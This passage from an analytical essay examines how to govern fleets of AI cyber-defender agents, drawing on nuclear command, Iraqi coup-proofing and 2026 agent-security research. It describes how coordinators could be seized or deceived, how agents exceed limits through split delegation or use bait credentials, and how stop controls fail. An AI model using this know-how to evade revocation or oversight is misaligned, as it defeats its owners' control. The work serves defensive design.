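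Iraq's war with Iran is one of Talmadge's main cases. Saddam Hussein invaded in September 1980 with an army he had organised largely to prevent coups. The invasion stalled within weeks, and by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven his forces out of most of the land they had taken. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip, and Iraqi counterattacks failed to win it back.

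Saddam then began to fear defeat more than he feared his own officers. He promoted more capable commanders, gave them more freedom, and expanded the Republican Guard, which had begun as a force to protect the regime. Its units rehearsed large operations together. In April 1988 they retook Faw in about a day and a half. More victories followed, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that July. Saddam did not lose power by loosening the controls, and he ruled until the American invasion of 2003.

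The main criticism of this inference is that much else had changed by 1988. Iran was exhausted, Iraq used nerve gas, and the United States was giving Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions. Any of these could explain part of the improvement. Talmadge replies that Iraq had material advantages for much of the war but still fought badly until it changed how it ran its army. That makes her explanation more plausible, but a single country's war cannot show how much each cause contributed.

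The case supports part of Torges's claim. Saddam adopted containment because it protected him, and gave up some of it when an outside enemy became the greater threat. Designers of an AI defence should expect similar pressure. Limits on each coordinator's reach may seem sensible in peacetime and then be lifted during the first serious attack, when capturing the command would also be most useful to an adversary.

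Saddam guarded against coups by keeping his units apart so that they could not plot, and by making the important decisions himself. A federated defence could avoid this, the most damaging part of coup-proofing, by dividing authority among members who share warnings freely. The Iraqi case is therefore stronger evidence against a divided force controlled by a suspicious leader than against independent defenders who cooperate.

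### Connecting American forces in one network

The United States is trying to make its forces act more like a single unit. Its Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) programme aims to connect sensors and weapons across the military services, and eventually with allies. An army radar operator who sees incoming missiles may now spend minutes relaying the warning to ships and aircraft. In Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), an executive at a software company describes the goal as letting a ship, a radar and an interceptor "see the same picture and respond as one".

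The military services must pool information to see the same picture, and they must also pool some decisions to respond together. If software used that shared picture to help a ship and an interceptor choose targets, an adversary who altered it could misdirect both. The executive John Breitenbach says that spreading data across more networks gives attackers more places to enter.

He also expects units to lose contact often and says their systems must keep working when this happens. A unit that has to fight while cut off needs authority in advance, which raises Eisenhower's problem again. The article quotes companies that sell parts of these networks, so it is better evidence of what the programme is for than of how well it works.

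The US military already uses AI in its operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Nuclear command is separate from such systems in principle but less so in practice. Hays writes that the modernisation of nuclear command has to fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), and warns that the safety and control of the weapons must not suffer as a result. Responsibility for the modernisation is still spread across several organisations.

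### Human control and fail-safe reviews

Governments have agreed fairly easily that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi said so in November 2024. A US defence law for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for human action to carry it out. The head of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but that a human would remain "in the loop". These commitments restrict machines but not the president's own authority, as Torges would predict.

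Banning automated launch would still leave much of the nuclear command process open to corruption. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the gravest risks, such as automated launch, are well understood and fairly easy to ban. Subtler risks come from AI in nearby systems, including sensors, intelligence reports and planning tools. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many others feed them information. An error in one system could pass through several others before reaching the president, who might not know that AI had shaped the information. An adversary could also fake a video of a foreign leader during a crisis. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

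In September 2026 Isabelle Williams made a similar case in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that if AI prepares the assessments and leaves no time to question them, it is unclear what human control means. She proposes that every nuclear state carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how a system could allow accidental or unauthorised use. The new reviews would have to drop some old assumptions, such as that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that tests can show this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between countries that turn the general principle of human control into working safeguards.

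A fail-safe review would suit a command of AI defenders well, because reviewers could try to forge an order, take over a coordinator, or slip false reports to the commander and see who notices. But the commander would have to give reviewers access to his most secret systems, and he could ignore their findings unless another body had the power to make him act.

### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear command protects physical objects that are hard to make and that a government can count. If someone steals a warhead, they have only that one, and the owner can see that it is missing. AI defenders are software, so someone who steals a defender's files can run as many copies as their computers can handle, and can remove whatever check made the original refuse bad orders. The locks on the original defenders would still protect them but would not stop anyone from using the copies.

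The two-person rule relies on the two people being different. Officers have different memories and fears, so one may notice what the other misses. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that commanders who rely on the same models lose this diversity, and with it the chance that someone will recognise what the models cannot. Two copies of one AI would be an even worse pair of key-holders, because a deceptive report that persuades one will very probably persuade the other.

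A warhead also has no aims of its own. It can malfunction, but it cannot hide a fault from inspectors or persuade its crew to enter the code. Nuclear safeguards were built against enemies, accidents and disloyal people, so their record offers little evidence about how to guard against the misaligned components that Torges lists as adversaries.

Nuclear forces and AI defenders differ most in how often they have to act. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A missile that stays in its silo does no damage that day, whereas a defender AI that does nothing leaves its owner exposed. Feaver and Geers point out that the American military has always prepared for nuclear war without fighting one, but somebody is attacking its networks almost all the time. If a defence took ten million actions a day and one in a million was a harmful mistake, it would make ten harmful mistakes a day,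 so its designers could not aim for "never" in the nuclear sense.

Constant action lets a command learn from real attacks and measure its error rate, which nuclear planners cannot do. Many defensive actions are also reversible. For example, an engineer can reconnect a machine that a defender cut off by mistake. Feaver and Geers find delegation easier to justify for defensive cyber operations than for attacks, because a defender can stop an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, while retaliation requires a known culprit. Administrators already block malicious code on their own networks without presidential approval, but acting on other people's machines can require the owners' permission. In 2011, the American government had to notify owners and get their permission before it removed Coreflood, a criminal network's software, from their computers.

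Their argument for caution about wider delegation depends partly on how fast attacks move. In 2017 they wrote that although signals travel quickly, most cyber operations moved at a human pace and gave defenders several chances to intervene. The Modern War Institute describes an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which an AI did most of the work against roughly thirty organisations, faster than any human team could, while people made only a handful of decisions. Against such an attack, a second approval from a person may come too late for the first response. It could still come in time for slower, more damaging responses, such as erasing a company's servers or entering a network in another country.

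## Designs between one command and none

A defence can share some authority without handing all of it to one commander. In 2026 software engineers published plans and prototypes for many of the parts this would need, such as permissions that expire and signed records that let one company check another's orders. This work shows what people can build, but it is much weaker evidence that the result would survive an attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of AI agent security and looked closely at 22 that had released code, data or attack prompts. Most of the attacks in them targeted single agents. Complex teams of agents and long-running attacks received less attention, and few tests used an attacker who adapts to the defence.

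### One warning and five designs

Suppose that ten organisations each run 100 defender AIs. One of them is a cloud company whose data centre stores records for several hospitals. A bank's defender notices strange traffic from the data centre, concludes that a hostile AI has taken over machines there, and proposes cutting the data centre off. The cloud company could disconnect it, or the other organisations could each block its traffic. If the warning is true, a delay may let the hostile AI copy itself elsewhere. But the hospitals would needlessly lose access to their records if the warning is false.

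With independent defenders, the bank blocks the traffic within seconds and tells nobody. The other owners carry on as normal until the AI reaches them or the news becomes public. A false alarm harms only the bank, which loses whatever it kept in the data centre. An adversary who seizes, impersonates or deceives one owner gains at most that owner's 100 defenders and has to start again with the next. The adversary's best target is the cloud company, because only that company can disconnect the AI at the source.

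With shared warnings, the bank alerts a hub, which passes the warning to everyone, and each owner decides what to do. One owner's software may block the data centre at once while another owner waits for its security staff to arrive in the morning. A false warning therefore causes a patchy outage. An adversary who impersonates the hub can invent warnings, and one who seizes it can also hold back real ones, but neither can give an order. This protection depends on the owners checking the warnings they receive. If nine of the ten have set their defenders to block any site the hub names, a warning has the same effect as an order.

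Under a quorum, all ten members agree to block a site once seven of them confirm that it is hostile. Software can collect seven votes in seconds, but people might need hours. The members also need a way to confirm the warning. If only four of them exchange enough traffic with the data centre to see the signs themselves, at least three of the seven voters must rely on someone else's report. An adversary must capture seven members to forge a decision and four to prevent one, but corrupting a report that many members rely on may be easier than either. A false alarm that wins the vote cuts the hospitals off from every member, just as a commander's order would.

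A narrow command can only make all the defenders block one named site for 30 minutes. It cannot erase machines, and seven of the owners must agree to extend the block. The order goes out in seconds, and the owners then have half an hour to check the evidence. If the warning is false, the hospitals lose access for 30 minutes. An adversary who seizes, impersonates or corrupts the command can impose only short blocks. A hundred at once could still do great damage, so the command also needs a limit on the total number of blocks. The expiry can also help a hostile AI that has captured four owners, because they can refuse to extend the block and the data centre then comes back online with the AI still in it.

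A full command holds every owner's credentials, so it can disconnect the data centre at the source and wipe the machines without the cloud company's consent. If the warning is false, the hospitals' records may be lost for good. An adversary who seizes this command controls all 1,000 defenders, and forged orders or false reports can misdirect all of them too.

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on a breach or an experiment, and R marks one that rests on reasoning alone.

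| Design | Who decides | Time to respond | If the warning is false | Gain from seizure | Gain from impersonation | Gain from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defenders | Each owner | Seconds for the bank, perhaps days for others (E) | The bank loses a connection (R) | One owner's defenders (E) | One owner's defenders, briefly (R) | One owner misled at a time (R) |
| Shared warnings | Each owner, once warned | Seconds to warn, up to days to act (E) | Some owners block the site (R) | False or missing warnings (R) | False warnings (R) | False warnings with genuine signatures (R) |
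| Quorum of seven | Any seven owners | Seconds by software, hours by people (R) | Everyone blocks the site if seven agree (R) | One vote per owner captured (R) | One vote per forged signature (R) | Up to ten votes, if members share a source or model (E) |
| Narrow command | The command, then the owners | Seconds (R) | Everyone blocks the site for 30 minutes (R) | Short blocks until the owners end its powers (R) | Short blocks (R) | Short blocks (R) |
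| Full command | The command | Seconds, if orders arrive (E) | Everyone loses the site, and recovery is slow (E) | All 1,000 defenders (E) | All 1,000, until someone notices (E) | Harmful orders that look normal (E) |

Even the E entries are indirect. The evidence about seizing a full command, for instance, comes from Stryker's management console and similar services, which did not direct AI defenders. The three middle designs have only two E entries in total, and the narrow command has none, so its favorable entries in the table are untested predictions.

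### What central and federated control each make easier

Engineers who design systems of AI agents for ordinary business face a similar choice. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) compares central and federated control in a general plan for running agents across many machines and companies. Central control gives everyone the same rules, one register of agents and one audit trail, but a failure at the centre affects everyone, decisions may queue up there, and local owners lose some independence. Federation lets each owner keep control of its own systems, but members work from outdated information, negotiate over whom to trust, write conflicting rules, and learn late that someone has withdrawn a permission.

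Sharma and Shah think neither central nor local control is better everywhere, and suggest a layered design. A local system would make low-risk decisions itself and consult a higher authority about those that are ambiguous, cross organisational borders or could do serious harm. They also think news that an agent has lost its authority should reach everyone fast, but a description of what the agent can do may be a little out of date without causing trouble.

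The paper presents this as an architecture that has not been tested at large scale, and it lists consistent revocation in federations and conflicts between members' rules as unsolved problems. The plan also addresses capture less well than breakdown. Its table of representative threats includes a poisoned register and a fake human approver, but not an adversary who has taken over the control system itself.

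### Authority that expires

Defenders can obey a narrow command safely only if they can check its limits for themselves. In Sharma and Shah's plan, every grant of authority states which actions it permits, on which data or systems, with what budget and until when. An agent that passes on its authority cannot make the new grant broader, larger or longer than its own. In one example, an agent may read one case file and summarise it, but may not change the file or use an outside network, and its permission ends after five minutes. A grant for the data centre could name the site, permit blocking but not erasing, and end after half an hour.

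An agent can still exceed a limit by delegating the same permission to several others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two others. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items. A coordinator with permission to block one data centre could cause two blocks in the same way. The remedy is a shared count of the actions still allowed, which each defender checks and reduces in a single step before it acts. But defenders that lose contact with the count must either stop or risk exceeding the limit.

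Expiry creates another problem, because somebody must keep renewing the grants. Short grants give a thief little time to use them, but they make the renewal office worth attacking. If every grant lasts 30 minutes, an adversary who jams that office for 30 minutes disarms the whole defence without capturing any of it. Owners could reduce this risk by letting defenders keep a few reversible powers that never expire, such as blocking traffic to their own networks.

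### Local action on stored rules

Defenders can also act together without waiting for orders if they already hold the same rules. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a central office write the rules and that a small program beside each agent, called a sidecar, enforce them. Every message the agent sends and every tool it uses must go through the sidecar, which can allow the action, refuse it, remove sensitive details or ask a person. The central office takes no part in individual decisions, so the sidecars could keep applying its rules if they lost contact with it. The commander's subordinates in the perimeter-defence game had nothing similar and waited for orders.

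In the data-centre case, each defender might already have a rule to block any site for 30 minutes if three named monitors report it. An adversary who seized the central office could not order a block, but could send out a new rule with the same effect. Owners could insist on a day's delay before new rules take effect, which would give them time to read each one, but defenders would then have to respond to every new kind of attack with rules at least a day old.

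Tran and colleagues offer their plan as a starting point for research and acknowledge several weaknesses. An attacker can get a harmful action approved by manipulating the information an agent gives its sidecar. Fixed rules also work poorly when agents create new helpers or adopt new tools, as defenders in a long fight probably would.

Stored rules must also cover what happens when an agent loses contact with the centre. Sharma and Shah say that an agent must never treat lost contact as permission to ignore its limits. This stops an adversary from removing the defenders' limits by cutting a cable. But if blocking a data centre that holds hospital records counts as a high-risk action that needs the centre's approval, cutting the cable also prevents the block. To avoid this, the owners would have to decide in advance to allow short blocks without approval, and accept that some hospitals will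 occasionally lose access to their records for half an hour by mistake.

### Taking authority back

Sometimes owners need to withdraw authority before it expires, such as when they discover that a coordinator is working for the adversary. Within one system, withdrawal can be very fast. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers set AI agents to attack a gateway that offered them a fake credential as bait. Three agents used it 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, and the gateway immediately cut each of them off. It refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access, because each agent had its own signed identity.

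This was a small test against clumsy attackers. All 90 of their attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist, so their failure to steal anything is weak evidence that the defence works. The trap also caught a legitimate agent, which already had a valid key but used the "leaked" one instead and lost its access. A defence that revokes access automatically will sometimes cut off its own members, and an adversary could try to cause this by leaving tempting credentials where honest defenders will find them.

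Revocation is harder when authority has passed through several organisations. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority in recorded workflows of AI agents. Revocation that stopped at the border of the organisation that began it removed exactly the right agents in only 49% of cases. In all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority, it left at least one such agent with its authority. Revoking everything further down the chain wrongly cut off agents in all 320 cases where an agent had a second, valid source of authority.

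Liu and colleagues built a method that revokes an agent only when no valid chain of authority to it remains. Each organisation can check the result from signed records without consulting a central authority, and this check took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. The method assumes that one valid chain is enough, but a quorum requires several approvals. If an agent needs seven approvals and has exactly seven, it should lose its authority as soon as one member withdraws, even though six approvals remain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements need a different rule.

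Their method also leaves open how quickly the news of a revocation travels. For this they suggest working out how much an agent could do in the meantime:

actions after revocation = actions per second × (lifetime of a stored permission + delay in delivering the news)

Suppose a captured defender takes ten actions a second, stores each permission for a minute and receives notice ten seconds late when a permission is revoked. It could take 10 × (60 + 10) = 700 actions that its owners no longer allow. If permissions lasted five seconds, it could take 150, but every uncaptured defender would have to renew its permissions twelve times as often.

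Software may also fail to stop when someone tells it to. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used toolkits for building AI agents, and none of the toolkits fully enforced them. In the most common fault, an agent planned two actions in the same step, and a pause for human approval held back one while the other went ahead. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. In more ordinary tasks, the models tended to make changes one at a time, so the fault stayed hidden. Khan also built a gate outside the toolkits, which works only if no action can bypass it. In the tests, it prevented every violation and added about a thousandth of a second per action.

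Cancelling a coordinator's key may not stop orders it has already sent. Suppose a captured coordinator orders the cloud company's machines to wipe themselves, and the owners cancel its key a moment later. The coordinator's program stops, but the order is already in the cloud company's queue, where a machine may still carry it out. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) address this by having every system that could act on the old authority install a barrier against it and account for the orders it accepted earlier. In their tests, a late action got through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source, but failed in both runs that added barriers.

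The protocol reports that the old authority has ended, that it has not, or that its status is unknown. If a company will not let others inspect its queue, the status stays unknown, and Zhu and Wang do not let a timeout count as proof that the authority has ended. Owners of a federated defence would therefore have to share more information about their systems than many companies would like. No protocol can reverse every harm, because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, revocation cannot recall information that someone has already received.

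### Separate keys

If each owner keeps its own key, no single theft can reach hundreds of organisations the way the one at ConnectWise did. Owners can also use separate keys for different actions, so that the key for blocking traffic cannot authorise wiping a disk, and they can keep the disk-wiping key offline.

Separate keys create extra work and delay. Ten owners with three keys each have thirty keys to store, replace and sometimes lose, and the weakest owner may guard its keys badly. In an emergency, the person with the offline key may be asleep. Separate keys also provide little protection if all ten owners store them with the same cloud company, especially if the hostile AI has taken over that company's data centre.

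### Defenders built on different models

A quorum works best when its members make different mistakes. Buying AI from ten companies does not guarantee this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Owners who each choose the best defender on the market may therefore end up with ten that make the same mistakes.

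*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI models that forecast events, and estimated that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula given earlier for correlated monitors gives about 1.2, so by either estimate the second and third models add very little.

Owners may choose better if they measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and tested how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Texts with common patterns shrink more, so this roughly measures how similarly two models write. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions and measured how often each pair made the same mistake, on a scale where 0 is what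 chance would produce. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help, since the most similar pairs averaged 0.141 and the least similar averaged 0.139.

This is a useful way to screen models before buying them, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain. The models were also answering ordinary questions, whereas a hostile AI would search for an input that fools as many of them as possible. Nobody knows whether models that differ on this measure would resist such an input better.

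Diversity costs money because owners have to test and repair several systems, and they may have to accept some weaker ones. Diverse defenders may also disagree. If five of ten see an attack in the data centre's traffic and the other five see a large backup, owners learn that the evidence is unclear, but the group can't take any action that requires seven votes. Owners could set different thresholds for different actions, such as four votes for a 30-minute block, seven for a longer one and nine for wiping machines. Four captured defenders could then impose short blocks on anyone, so owners would be accepting more small mistakes in return for a faster response.

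### Who can remove a captured command

In Sharma and Shah's procedure for revoking authority, whoever granted the authority cancels it, the control system passes the cancellation down, and the agents below stop work. The procedure fails if the adversary has captured the control system, because the cancellation has to go through it. The owners therefore need a way to reach their defenders that bypasses the control system.

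Owners can remove a narrow command by declining to renew its powers, provided that they control renewal and the command doesn't. Removing a full command is much harder because the owners have given up their credentials and a thief may already have replaced the command's key. Two precautions would help if taken before the owners hand over control. Defenders could refuse any new command key unless seven owners had signed it. Each owner could also keep a physical switch that makes its defenders ignore the centre and return to local rules, though the owner would have to test it regularly and go without central help during each test.

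Suspending the command also requires a quorum of owners, and its size involves the usual trade-off. If any one owner can suspend it, an adversary needs to capture only one to leave the defence leaderless in the middle of an attack. If it takes nine, two captured owners can keep a corrupt command in place. Letting each owner withdraw only its own defenders avoids this trade-off, because no owner can then disarm the others. However, the command could no longer overrule an owner who protects a hostile AI, which was one of the main reasons for having it.

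A switch is also less useful against an insider. Owners can remove a hacker without much argument, but a legitimate commander misusing the defence will say that his orders are lawful, and he may be right. Private owners who disconnect from a government command might face prosecution, so a statute would have to give them the right to withdraw and specify who decides afterwards whether they used it properly. Courts and legislatures can remove the commander, though probably not within the minutes that AI defenders need to do serious harm.

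### Hidden centres in a federation

A federation may have no commander and still depend on something that one adversary could capture. Liu and colleagues' method is meant to work without a central authority at the moment of decision, but the organisations have to exchange their public keys beforehand, and the federation has to sign a list of every agent with valid authority, so whoever signs the list decides who belongs. Suppose a small office keeps the members' list for the ten defenders, and the quorum is fixed at seven votes. An adversary who takes over the office could add seven invented members and pass any decision it liked, without capturing any of the real ones. The members could prevent this by requiring seven of their own signatures for every change to the list, though this would slow admissions.

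A secretariat can gain influence without formal power. It decides which warnings to send first, drafts the rules and summarises the evidence before a vote. Members with few staff will probably follow its advice most of the time, particularly at night. An adversary who corrupted the secretariat could delay a genuine warning by ranking it last. Members could rotate the job or let any owner send warnings directly to all the others, but then they would have to sort through more duplicates and false alarms.

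Shared standards carry a similar but slower risk. If all ten owners adopt one definition of a hostile AI, somebody who helps write it can word it to exempt a particular kind of traffic. Members can read a standard before they adopt it, so a corrupted standard has to survive more scrutiny than a secret order does. But once they adopt it, every member will apply the flawed definition in good faith.

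Shared software is probably the most dangerous hidden centre, because it can act before anyone has read it. If all ten members count votes with the same program and install its updates automatically, the supplier can change all ten votes overnight. To find such weak points, the members could ask how many votes an adversary would control by holding each shared component for one day. If the answer is seven or more, the federation already has a command, probably with worse security than an official one. If five members used one voting program and five used another, written independently, neither supplier could forge a decision, though either could still block one. The members would have to pay for both programs and decide what happens when the two counts differ.
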